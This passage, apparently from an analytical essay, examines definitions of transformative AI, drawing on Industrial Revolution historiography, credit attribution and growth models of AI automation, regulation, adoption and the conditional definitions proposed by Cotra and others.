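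The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit so that the shares add up to the total. It averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could arrive. If AI arrives first, it adds nothing and energy then adds 27 points. If energy arrives first, AI adds the 27 points. Each factor averages 13.5 points, so neither is the main driver. Definition 1 would hold on Mackie's account of causes, because AI was an indispensable part of what produced the growth, but the technology clause would fail because AI tied with energy.

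Even the tie depends on how one counts the factors. Suppose cheap energy requires both new power stations and a new grid. If someone lists these separately, there are three indispensable factors with 9 points each, and energy gets twice as much credit as AI. Listing AI's software and chips separately, while treating energy as one factor, would reverse the result, even though the economy is the same in both cases.

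The factors can be ranked when each has some effect by itself. Suppose growth would be 3% with neither factor, 10% with AI alone, 5% with cheap energy alone, and 30% with both. Removing AI then lowers growth by 25 points, and removing cheap energy lowers it by 20. Averaging each factor's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added gives AI 16 points and energy 11. AI is the main driver by either method. But reaching this verdict about a real transition would require knowing how fast the world would have grown with only one of the two factors, which can't be measured because no such world would exist.

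### What caused the Industrial Revolution

Definition 1 uses the industrial revolution as a model, but historians only partly agree on what precipitated it. They broadly agree that new technology was the immediate cause of growth, but disagree about why people invented that technology in eighteenth-century Britain. Their explanations include prices, ideas, institutions, coal and colonies.

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, Allen argues that machines which replaced labour with coal and capital paid for themselves only in Britain, because wages there were unusually high and energy was unusually cheap. He thinks steam engines also depended on the seventeenth-century discoveries that the atmosphere has weight and that condensing steam creates a vacuum. Much of that science came from the Continent, but Allen holds that turning it into an engine was worth the cost only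 in Britain, where coal mines needed draining and supplied almost free fuel. He also considers capitalist institutions necessary for modern growth, though not sufficient.

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, puts more weight on ideas. Crafts (2010) compares the two men's books in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*. In Mokyr's account, the Enlightenment directed research towards practical problems, made its results easier to obtain and encouraged better economic policy, while Britain had craftsmen skilled enough to use those results. Against Allen, he argues that firms try to save on every cost, not just wages, and that only 21% of British inventions at the end of the eighteenth century were meant to save labour. Allen replies with a sample of 79 inventors. About half had some link to Enlightenment science, but such links were rare in textiles and metals, which mattered much more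 to the economy than steam did. Crafts considers this at best a partial test, because Mokyr's argument rests largely on small improvements by craftsmen whose names nobody recorded.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast emphasized the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited royal power and, in their view, made property secure enough for people to invest. Allen objects that studies of interest rates find no break after 1688 and that property was at least as secure in France. He even suggests it was too secure there, since owners in Provence could block profitable irrigation schemes. Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, stressed Britain's accessible coal and its merchants' access to land in the Americas, both of which relieved a land shortage that also held back the richest parts of China. Mokyr doubts that such advantages were decisive, noting that Spain had more colonies, France was larger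 and the Netherlands was richer.

Some of these disagreements are about the facts, but assigning credit is difficult even when figures are available, as with the spinning jenny, a machine that let one person spin several threads at once. Allen calculated that buying a jenny around 1780 would have earned 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and he assumed that buyers required 15%. Wages were lower in France and jennies cost more, so Crafts calculated the return for each combination of wages and jenny prices.

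| | English wages | French wages |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny at the English price | 38% | 24% |
| Jenny at the French price | 13.5% | 2.5% |

With either country's wages, a jenny would have been worth buying at the English price but not at the French price. Crafts concludes that low wages were not the reason the French did without it. Averaging over the two orders, as in the case of AI and energy, attributes 23 points of the 35.5-point gap to the price of the machine and 12.5 to wages. So figures for every combination can reveal a main driver, but it may not be very stable. If people used the jenny for half the day on 300 days a year, rather than 40% of the day on 250 days as Allen assumed, the French return would rise to 18% and the machine would have been worth buying in both countries. Crafts also finds that the jenny would have been profitable in England from about 1650, so profitability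 does not explain why James Hargreaves invented it more than a century later.

More recent work has not settled the matter. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares growth across English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. Industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high, while banks, literacy and nearness to coal explained little. These results look like the opposite of Allen's theory, which compares Britain with other countries and so has a different causal field, in Mackie's terms. Every English county had the same Parliament and the same access to the colonies, so comparing counties cannot show whether either mattered.

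Karnofsky's "widely credited" criterion works poorly for the Industrial Revolution, because experts still disagree about its main driver after more than two centuries. Allen describes how most historians in the 1960s dismissed the influence of scientific discovery on the new technology, and he argues that they went too far, so a survey of experts could have given different results in different decades. Mokyr received formal credit for his work when he shared the 2025 Nobel economics prize. But Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) attributes the award to his having identified the "prerequisites" for sustained growth, among them scientific explanations of why innovations work and a society open to change. Calling something a prerequisite is a weaker claim than calling it the main driver, since it means only that growth required it.

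Crafts suggests that Allen's and Mokyr's explanations are compatible and may differ only on the relative importance of the causes. Perhaps the Enlightenment made people quicker to respond to opportunities, and Britain's wages and prices created those opportunities. If so, the industrial revolution resembles the case of AI and cheap energy, in that at least two factors needed each other. Since the industrial revolution sets the standard for a transition, it would be odd to demand more of AI than of any of that revolution's causes. The most defensible reading of "precipitates" is that AI was one of the transition's causes, and that without AI the transition would have come much later or not at all. This reading still requires a judgment about what counts as "much later", but it doesn't require ranking the causes.

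### AI that acts through an invention

AI could also bring about a transition by helping to invent something else. The scientist clause covers this route. It sensibly requires people to credit the invention and not the AI, since people tend to remember the invention they can see. For example, few would credit the industrial revolution to the physicists who weighed the atmosphere.

Coal may have worked indirectly in the same way. A working-paper version of *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* finds that coal was unimportant for powering early textile machinery but vital as a source of cheap heat. Over centuries, cheap heat let Britain build up metalworking industries, which trained the artisans who made industrial machinery possible. Mokyr (2021) names apprenticeship as the chief source of such technical skills. If coal mattered mainly because it helped produce skilled workers, a statistical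 comparison that controls for skill could make it look nearly irrelevant.

The averaging method can hide an indirect cause even more completely. In the earlier case, growth reaches 30% only with both AI and cheap energy. If AI invented the energy source and people could not have done so, AI has to arrive first. It adds nothing when it arrives, and energy then adds 27 points, so the method attributes the whole increase to energy. Asking what would have happened without AI gives a more sensible answer, because there would have been no cheap energy and growth would have stayed at 3%.

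That question also separates cases that the scientist clause treats alike. Suppose AI systems design the energy source in 2040. If human scientists would otherwise have designed it in 2041, AI brought the transition forward by only a year, which hardly seems transformative. If they would have needed until 2090, AI precipitated the transition on any reasonable reading. The clause doesn't distinguish these cases because it depends on whether the AI could have done the research unaided, not on how long people would have taken.

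It also misses some contributions altogether. AI might supply a single step that human researchers had failed to complete, such as finding a material that works for a power station, while people do everything else. The AI would not meet the scientist clause because it cannot perform all the functions of a scientist, and the power station would not fall under the technology clause because it contains no AI. Definition 1 would still apply if people could not have found the material for another 50 years.

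Allen asks a very similar question about history: "Did modern science precipitate modern industry?" He answers that the physics was necessary for the steam engine, but that without Britain's wages and prices, Newton's work would have brought England no more economic benefit than Galileo's brought Italy. Evidently he thinks a cause must be more than necessary to precipitate a change. He also explains that the historian Hall found no link between discovery and technology because he looked only at 1760–1830, when the discoveries that mattered came before 1700. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, half a century before the usual starting date of the industrial revolution. Someone who judged a future transition only by the AI in use during its years of fastest growth could make the same mistake.

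## How economic, political and institutional conditions decide the outcome

A transition depends on AI's abilities and on background conditions, which are the other economic, political and institutional facts that affect whether it happens. These conditions can differ enough between two countries for the same system to cause a transition in one and hardly affect the other. Allen argues that the steam engine was worth building only where wages and fuel prices favoured it, and AI may likewise depend on local circumstances.

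Suppose firms in a rich country and a poor one can both buy an AI system that can do nearly any job, and that using it to do one person's work costs $30,000 a year. If employing someone costs $60,000 a year in the rich country and $10,000 in the poor one, firms in the rich country have a reason to switch at once, while firms in the poor country would triple their costs by switching. If the price of the system halved every two and a half years and wages stayed the same, switching would start to save firms in the poor country money after about four years.

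The poor country could still go through the transition first. Firms in the rich country may have to rebuild offices and factories laid out for human workers, and doctors and lawyers there may persuade parliament to reserve much of their work for people. The poor country may have fewer of these buildings and laws. It is also possible that the company that owns the system will decide not to sell it to either country.

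| Background condition | When it prevents or delays a transition | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost compared with wages | people are cheaper than the AI | cheaper computing or higher wages |
| Complementary investment | there are too few chips, robots or power stations, or workplaces suit only people | money and time |
| Tasks that stay human | the AI cannot do some tasks, or customers want a person to do them | better AI or different tastes |
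| Regulation | the law bans the AI, or requires a person to do or check the work | a change in the law |
| Public resistance | workers, voters or customers refuse to accept the AI | persuasion, or compensation for those who lose |
| Withholding | the firm or state that has the AI keeps it from others | a decision by the owner, or a rival's system |

Some of these conditions mainly affect when a transition happens, and others can limit its size. If the obstacle is cost, falling prices might remove it within a few years, but a law that reserves work for people could last as long as voters want it.

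### Running costs, wages and savings

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu work out how cheap AI labour would have to be for an economy to grow by more than 30% a year. They leave technological progress out of this calculation to see whether cheap labour would be enough by itself. Workers, who may be people or AI systems, produce output together with capital such as buildings and machines. People save part of their income and spend it on more AI workers and more capital, which then produce more income. Growth passes 30% if

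c ≤ $150,000 × v^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an AI system that does one worker's job and v is the share of income that the economy saves. The $150,000 reflects the size of the US capital stock and labour force.

AI would cause explosive growth in an economy that saves 20% of its income, an ordinary rate for a Western country, if an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. The limit is about $5,600 for an economy that saves 10% and about $40,500 for one that saves 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost at about $15,000, based on chip and electricity prices when they wrote and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, the same AI would cause explosive growth in the economy that saves 20% but not in the one that saves 10%.

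The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, an AI worker costs $150,000 and an economy would have to save everything it earned. If chips and machines wear out at 30% a year, the required savings rate doubles to about 40%, which some East Asian countries have managed. The calculation also leaves out robots and the likely rise in chip prices from heavy demand. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving of hardware prices about every two and a half years, which would make computing ten times cheaper in a little over eight years. Because the model simplifies so much, they don't strongly endorse the result.

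Whether robots replace workers depends as much on wages as on the price of machines. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek define transformative AI as AI that lets capital substitute for labour closely enough to drive growth by itself. In one of their models, the technology to build robots that can do any worker's job exists from the start, but nobody builds them until the economy has enough capital per worker. While machines are scarce, giving existing workers another ordinary machine adds more to output than building a robot. As machines accumulate, workers become scarce relative to machines, wages rise, and building robots becomes profitable.

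If capital earns a third of income, a robot that replaces one worker is profitable in this model when capital per worker exceeds half the robot's price. Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, come to about $424,000 per worker, so a $200,000 robot would easily be profitable there. It would not be profitable in a country with $50,000 of capital per worker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that as long as someone can build machines that do all work, at whatever cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. Low wages would then delay a transition but not prevent it, provided the country keeps getting richer.

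### Old factories and new motors

A technology can be useful for decades before firms reorganise to take full advantage of it. The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared the computer with electric power. Edison's generating stations in New York and London dated from 1881, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

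David argued that the delay occurred largely because it was unprofitable to replace "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for water and steam power (quoted in Faster, Please!, *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). Owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power but kept the old central system. In the 1920s, factories began to give each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) found that electricity reduced the energy needed to run machinery, but that the more important gain was more output from the same capital and labour.

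The owners' reluctance made sense. Suppose an old steam factory, whose building and machines are already paid for, makes a batch of cloth for $100. An electric factory could make the batch for $70, plus $40 towards a new building and machines. The owner does better to keep the old factory, because switching would raise the total to $110 a batch. But a newcomer has to pay for a building and machines either way. If a new steam factory also needs $40 a batch for those, the newcomer would pay $140 a batch with steam and $110 with electricity, and so chooses electricity. A country whose industry is young may therefore adopt the technology before a country that industrialised earlier, even when both face the same prices.

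Firms that already have staff, software and procedures are in a similar position with AI. These arrangements will eventually change, so the obstacle is mostly temporary, as it was for electric motors. The limit on chip supply is also partly temporary. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That is about as many researchers as the world has, but only 6% of the US labour force. Chip capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that rate, it could match the US labour force in a little over three years, if there were enough electricity and nobody needed the chips for anything else.

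### How the remaining human tasks limit output

Suppose that a unit of output takes an hour of work, made up of many tasks in fixed proportions. AI takes over a share s of these tasks and does them x times as productively as people did. They now take s/x of an hour, while the other tasks still take 1 − s. Output per hour, starting from 1, becomes

Y = 1/(s/x + (1 − s)).

As x grows without limit, s/x approaches zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − s). If a law reserves 10% of tasks for people, output can rise at most tenfold, no matter how good AI becomes at the other 90%. The table also shows the growth rate if the largest possible rise is spread evenly over 10 or 30 years, ignoring growth from any other source.

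| Tasks reserved for people | Output if x = 10 | Output if x = 100 | Upper limit | Growth per year over 10 years | Growth per year over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 | 58% | 17% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 7% | 2% |

A country that reserves 10% of tasks for people and reaches the resulting limit on output in 10 years passes a test of 20% annual growth. With the same AI, it fails if adoption takes 30 years, and a country that reserves half of all tasks fails in both cases. The share of reserved tasks does not decide the result alone, since even a doubling of output would pass if it took less than four years. Better AI also raises output much less where more tasks are reserved. Raising x from 10 to 100 increases output by 74% if the law reserves 10% of tasks, but by only 9% if it reserves half.

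The model is a simple version of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency for sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of an economy. With 10% of tasks reserved for humans and x at 10, those tasks grow from 10% of working time to 53%. The economist Ben Jones used this kind of argument against Davidson's forecast of 30% growth. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, he explains that once people get very good at one thing, they end up concentrating on what they do less well. American families bought more clothes as clothes became cheaper, but by the mid-twentieth century their closets were full, and they spent the savings on health care, education and recreation, which need more labour.

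Jones's argument is weaker if people can replace some of what humans produce with more of what AI produces. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when tasks must stay in fixed proportions and rises as it becomes easier to replace one task with another. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version of the task model, if a share h of tasks stays human and σ is below 1, output can rise by a factor of (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). When σ is zero, this reduces to the simple limit of 1/h. The last row below extends their calculation to the case where half of all tasks stay human.

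| Tasks that stay human | Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | σ = 1/3 | σ about 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8 times | 11 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu think that people would insist on a human for only 5 to 10% of current tasks, and that σ is closer to 0.7 than to 1/3. On those assumptions, the human tasks would hardly restrict growth. But the figures in the last column assume unlimited AI work on every automated task. They concede that if AI added only nine times the existing input to each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation. The evidence about σ also comes largely from how the US economy has substituted capital for labour so far, which may be a poor guide to an economy in which AI does nearly everything.

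People also disagree about the 5 to 10%. Understanding AI's examples include a parent who would not leave a child with a robot, however competent, and customers who pay for a barista even though a machine makes excellent coffee. Korinek adds religious services, sport and the oversight of AI. AI may be able to do all of this work. If customers in one country insist on human teachers and nurses and customers in another don't, h differs between the two countries even though the AI is the same.

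The same drop in the human share of tasks can also raise output more when that share is already small. Suppose that tasks come in fixed proportions, that AI does its tasks at negligible cost, and that a government opens one more percentage point of tasks to AI each year. Output grows by 2% in the year the human share falls from 50% to 49%, by 11% when it falls from 10% to 9%, and by 25% when it falls from 5% to 4%. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same point about automation in general. Minor changes to the law could therefore matter more late in the process than sweeping changes did earlier.

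The same arithmetic applies to a single product. Suppose AI makes programmers three times as fast at writing code, and writing code is 30% of the work of making new software. A company could then release 25% more software with the same staff. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 43%, because design, testing and talks with customers would take as long as before. The task model also leaves out demand, and people may not want much more software than they already have.

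### Laws and public resistance

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss several ways governments could restrict AI: limits on the largest training runs, copyright rules that keep developers from using data, and bans on unsupervised AI in places such as courtrooms and hospitals. These bans directly determine the share of tasks that people still do. Limits on training runs would work for a time because the runs need a great deal of hardware, but the limits would become harder to enforce as better methods reduced the computing required.

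They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10 to 33%. They expect governments to control AI about as imperfectly as they have controlled nuclear weapons, because a country that restricts AI gives up both income and military strength. To prevent explosive growth, most major countries would have to keep their restrictions in place for decades.

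One country could still go through a transition with little visible effect on world output. Suppose a country that produces a quarter of world output grows at 30% a year with AI, while every other country bans AI and grows at 3%. World output grows by only about 10% in the first year. World growth takes seven years to reach 20%, and by then the country's economy has grown more than sixfold and accounts for 63% of world output. For most of that time, a definition based on gross world product would miss the transition that the country's people were living through, and other governments would see a rival's economy growing much faster than their own.

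Resistance is likely to depend on who loses and whether anyone compensates them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy up to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. In their extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. But the total pay of people in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) is 31% lower, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed. A transfer worth about 9% of GDP would restore those workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off, but Korinek and colleagues point out that transfers on that scale have no precedent.

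Compensating workers is harder to afford when AI replaces them without being much better at their jobs. In another example, AI is less capable, 90% of its use replaces workers, and capital is scarce. Output is only 7.2% higher, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain. Voters might therefore have more reason to oppose a mediocre AI than a very good one. The model leaves out politics, so none of its scenarios includes how a government might respond to 17.9% unemployment among office workers.

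### Systems that their owners withhold

A developer can also keep a system from the public when no law requires it. For example, a company might cancel the release of a new model because it did not reliably stay within its developers' limits in internal tests. The cancellation would not change what the model can do, but it would delay a transition that depended on wide use.

Withholding a system has less effect if a rival soon releases something similar. The owner can also still use the system, so a company that sold nothing could cause a transition by having its AI do research. A developer that releases an unreliable system may find that customers want people to check its work. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this problem as another reason why people would still do some tasks. If people still did a quarter of tasks and σ were only 1/3, output could rise eightfold, and they accept that growth might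 then stay below 30%.

States have tried to withhold technology too. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods to itself. Workers and blueprints left anyway, smugglers took out machines, and Parliament repealed the policy once it looked futile. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that regulation is unlikely to hold back a very profitable technology. But England wanted the machines in full use at home, so the case is better evidence about keeping technology from foreigners than about a government restricting AI among its own citizens. AI that runs only in its owner's data centres may also be harder to smuggle than a blueprint.

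### What growth models take for granted

Growth models that predict a takeoff usually leave out most of these obstacles. The simplest case in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* has no voting, strikes or refusals to sell. It treats machines and people as perfect substitutes, so output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are their productivities. A can be read as the number of new machines one machine can build in a year. Growth is then rapid unless machines build new ones very slowly or people save almost nothing.

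Growth after full automation also depends on how much income goes to owners of natural resources, a share that economists can partly measure. Labour and capital can then grow without limit, and only resources such as land stay fixed. If fixed resources earn a constant share of income, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by that share. Trammell and Korinek put the share at no more than 5% today. With technological progress of 1% a year, a 5% share gives output growth of 20% a year, and a 10% share gives 10%. The same machines could therefore meet the 20% threshold or reach only half of it, depending on the resource share.

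Trammell and Korinek also consider AI that automates research but leaves ordinary production to people. In the most standard model, given the usual estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, this raises long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. If the population grows by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5%, although it could be much faster for a while as spending on automated research increased. In some other models, firms pay for research because a successful invention gives them a temporary monopoly. If AI produced inventions so quickly that each monopoly lasted only a few weeks, firms would have little reason to pay for the next one, and automating research might not raise growth at all. Government funding might avoid this problem, so rules about who funds science could decide the outcome.

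Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth, assuming AI that can do most or all of what workers do. They give each of five objections a 10 to 33% chance of preventing it: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They give each of the other four, including people's preference for human services, a 1 to 10% chance. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. They argue that the objections are not independent, because AI good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably help with the others. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century.

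That argument works well for engineering problems such as energy supply but seems less convincing for regulation, since more powerful AI might frighten governments into stricter rules. If Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is right, AGI would not meet a growth-based definition of transformative AI in about half of the futures where it exists. They also expect culture and institutions to influence which countries' growth accelerates first, as happened in the Industrial Revolution.

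### Ability and adoption in the 2026 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues separate AI's abilities from its use, so readers can see how much each contributes. In their model, m is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect, and d is the share of that work that people actually do with AI. Multiplying them gives the share of all work that involves AI. The scenarios are illustrations, with no probabilities attached.

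| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI can affect (m) | Use on those tasks (d) | Share of all work (m × d) | Productivity gain where people use AI | US growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 35% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 57% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 123% | 15.4% |

If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it as little as in the modest one, it would be involved in 10% of work instead of 30%. According to the paper's approximate formula, its contribution to productivity would fall from about 14% to about 5%. Because m and d enter the model only as a product, AI that can affect 50% of tasks and has 20% adoption gives the same result as AI that can affect 20% of tasks and has 50% adoption. Growth would be the same in both cases, so slow growth is weak evidence that AI lacks ability.

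The outcome also depends on how much the supply of capital grows when returns rise. Korinek and his colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases its supply by 3%. When they reran the extreme scenario with an increase of only 1%, output in 2030 was 21% above its path without AI, compared with 32% originally. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, it was 43% above. Average wages were 9% below their path without AI when capital was scarce and 30% above it when capital was unlimited. The speed at which wages adjust had less effect on output, which was 37% higher with fully flexible wages and 29% higher with very rigid ones. But it greatly affected unemployment among cognitive workers, which was 2.6% with fully flexible wages and 24% with very rigid ones.

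They describe AI as transformative in the extreme scenario, where US growth in 2030 is 15.4%. That is below the 20 to 30% threshold that Cotra and Davidson use, and growth in the rest of the world could well be lower. The scenarios stop in 2030 and leave out rapid advances in robotics, so they cannot show whether growth would later reach the threshold.

AI adoption was still limited in 2026. According to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and his colleagues cite, 18% of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% if larger employers are given more weight. They set d at 10% for mid-2026, because firms that use AI use it for few of their tasks. With m at 14%, AI was involved in about 1.4% of work. The extreme scenario requires d to rise from 10% to 60% in three and a half years. Korinek and his colleagues consider that slower than the recent spread of leading language models, but they note that technologies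 have historically spread much more slowly.

Most Americans seem to expect that AI will be able to do more work than people use it for. Korinek and his colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would match a skilled professional at six of eight listed tasks, but that people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. Running each respondent's answers through the model gave a median growth rate of 5.3% for 2030.

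### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI will lag behind its abilities for a long time. *AI as Normal Technology* counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. In slides with the same title, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". According to the Berkman Klein Center's page for one of his talks, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he distinguishes AI methods from the applications that firms build with them and from adoption by the people who have to change how they work. The publisher O'Reilly summarises the argument as saying that the pace of adoption sets the pace of change, and that economic, social and infrastructure factors slow it.

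Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make the related complaint that forecasters of AGI write as though AI would simply dissolve human institutions. The complaint is fair for any forecast that infers a transition from AI's abilities alone.

An online reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises, including that benchmark results can overstate how useful AI is in practice, that capable systems can be unreliable, and that adoption is slow in fields where mistakes are dangerous. It objects that they use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection has some merit, because slow adoption delays AI's effects but shows little about how large they will eventually be. Electric motors changed manufacturing a great deal, even though they took some forty years to provide half of its power.

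It is harder to say whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation. They reason mostly from how much more computing the harder tasks need, which doesn't address arguments about institutions. A better reason to expect a shorter lag is that AI able to do the work of engineers and managers might help with the reorganisation its adoption requires, which an electric motor could not do. People who benefit from the old arrangement could still block the changes, and AI has not yet helped reorganise enough firms to show how much difference such help would make.

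AI could take decades to spread and still be transformative under Karnofsky's first definition. Suppose people still did 10% of tasks, and tasks were needed in fixed proportions. If AI's effects took 30 years to spread, output would rise tenfold at about 8% a year. That is much more than the threefold rise between 1760 and 1840, but annual growth would stay below the 20% threshold of the growth test throughout. If governments promoted diffusion, as Narayanan recommends, and the same tenfold rise took 12 years, output would grow by 21% a year and the same AI would pass the test.

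## Definitions that ask what AI would do if it were deployed

Forecasters using an impact-based definition cannot classify an AI system until governments, firms and customers have responded to it. With a conditional definition they do not have to wait, because the classification depends on what the system would bring about if people used it. They can call a system transformative on the day its developer finishes it, even if managers are slow to adopt it or its owner keeps it secret. But the four main conditional definitions state different conditions, and each still depends partly on the world outside the system.

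### Use wherever it is profitable

Cotra wrote the most precise of the four definitions for *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. She defined such AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that it "is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that this seemed to have become the standard definition. He dislikes it, mainly because he thinks people could lose control of events before growth rises, but two of his scenarios are good tests of its condition about deployment.

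In the first scenario, superpowers in a sort of cold war keep most of the best AI research to themselves, so growth stays low although it could be rising. The hoarded AI would still be transformative under Cotra's definition, which sets aside hoarding and slow adoption by assuming that people use AI wherever it is profitable. In the second, a government and a technology company build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Hardly anyone earns that much, so using the AGI would almost never be profitable, and it would not meet Cotra's definition.

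It also depends on everything else that affects profit. Suppose AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for $22, while a bookkeeper costs $25, made up of $20 in wages and a 25% payroll tax. Switching to AI saves $3. If the government cut the tax to 5%, the bookkeeper would cost $21, which is $1 less than the AI. The bookkeeper would also be cheaper if insurance against the AI's mistakes cost $4 an hour. Enough changes like these across the economy could decide whether the AI is transformative, even if the software stayed the same.

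The definition is harder to apply when a law forbids a use. If a statute bars AI from prescribing drugs, "profitable" could mean profitable given the statute or profitable if the statute did not exist. On the first reading, a parliament could stop an AI from being transformative by banning enough of its uses. On the second, someone has to decide which laws to ignore, presumably not property and contract law, since nobody could sell anything at a profit without them. The first reading seems closer to Cotra's words, because a fine is a cost like any other. According to a summary of her report by the research group Epoch AI, she thought her model overestimated the probability of transformative AI in the near term because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation. That fits the first reading, but it also fits the second if she meant rules that slow down the building of AI.

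The profit from one copy also depends on how many others are running. Suppose an AI could replace any of America's 165 million workers at today's chip prices, but there are only enough chips for 10 million copies. Deploying it "everywhere" could mean using it in all 165 million jobs, as if there were enough chips. It could also mean using it in only the 10 million most valuable jobs, because competition for chips would raise their price until using AI in the other jobs was unprofitable. Cotra's remarks to Filan fit the first meaning better, since she spoke of many copies of a model "deployed everywhere".

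Growth rates are hard to interpret when a definition assumes that adoption has already happened. If every firm that could profit from an AI adopted it on the same day, all the gains would arrive together. An AI that raised output by 25% and then had no further effect would put growth within Cotra's range of 20 to 30% for one year, before growth returned to normal. She evidently wanted more than that, since she said in the same interview that if someone dropped a transformative model into the world, the economy would double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. A conditional definition based on growth needs a minimum duration, which her written wording lacks.

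Filan asked whether a definition that ignores what the program looks like might be too vague to work with. Cotra replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate, because people would otherwise argue about whether the AI was a single program or had feelings. Her forecast, though, needed something whose cost she could estimate, so she chose a "transformative model", a single trained model that would cause the transition if many copies of it were in use. Her reference point was a virtual human that could do a remote employee's work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person. She thought this would be sufficient but not quite necessary, since a model could make up for gaps in some areas by being superhuman in others. Judging what would transform the economy depends mostly on that comparison with a remote worker, and the growth figure mainly describes what many copies of such a worker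 would do.

### "Widely deployed" and "potential"

Epoch AI has also used a looser condition than Cotra's, under which AI is transformative if deploying it widely would bring about a change like the Industrial Revolution. This condition doesn't depend on profit, so payroll taxes and insurance premiums don't affect whether AI meets it. But the wide deployment it supposes may be impossible. If Kokotajlo's $10,000-an-hour AGI did the work of 165 million people for 2,000 hours a year each, it would cost $3,300 trillion a year, about 30 times what the whole world produces in that time. Deploying the AGI that widely would transform society, but only a society that had already been transformed could afford it.

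Epoch AI's summary of Cotra also leaves open what people would use the AI for. It describes a model of which "many copies" would have the required impact once they were running. A million copies answering customers' complaints would have a different effect from a million designing power stations. Cotra's own wording settles this, because firms would use copies wherever they earned the most, although those uses might not be the ones that changed the world most. Basic science often earns little for whoever pays for it, so a rule based on profit might leave out the use through which AI would transform the economy.

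Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask only for the potential to cause practically irreversible change across most of life. One can compare their wording with the others by writing E(a, C) for the size of the change that AI system a would cause under conditions C, and S for the size required. Definition 1 requires

E(a, C₀) ≥ S,

where C₀ is the world as it actually turns out. Cotra's test replaces C₀ with C₁, a world in which people use the software wherever it pays. "Potential" requires only that

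E(a, C) ≥ S for at least one C in K,

where K is the set of conditions that one is willing to consider. If K contains only C₀, the test is the same as Definition 1 (apart from any difference over S). Every condition added to K can let more systems in and never shuts one out.

If K includes every society that could exist, nearly any program qualifies. For example, a country might adopt a constitution under which the government goes to war whenever a certain chess program opens with the king's pawn. The program would then have the potential to change most aspects of life irreversibly, but only because of the constitution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone presumably mean conditions that could realistically arise, though they don't specify which. They wanted a term that drew attention to a broad spectrum of AI systems, and they admitted that its inclusiveness was a limitation as well as a strength.

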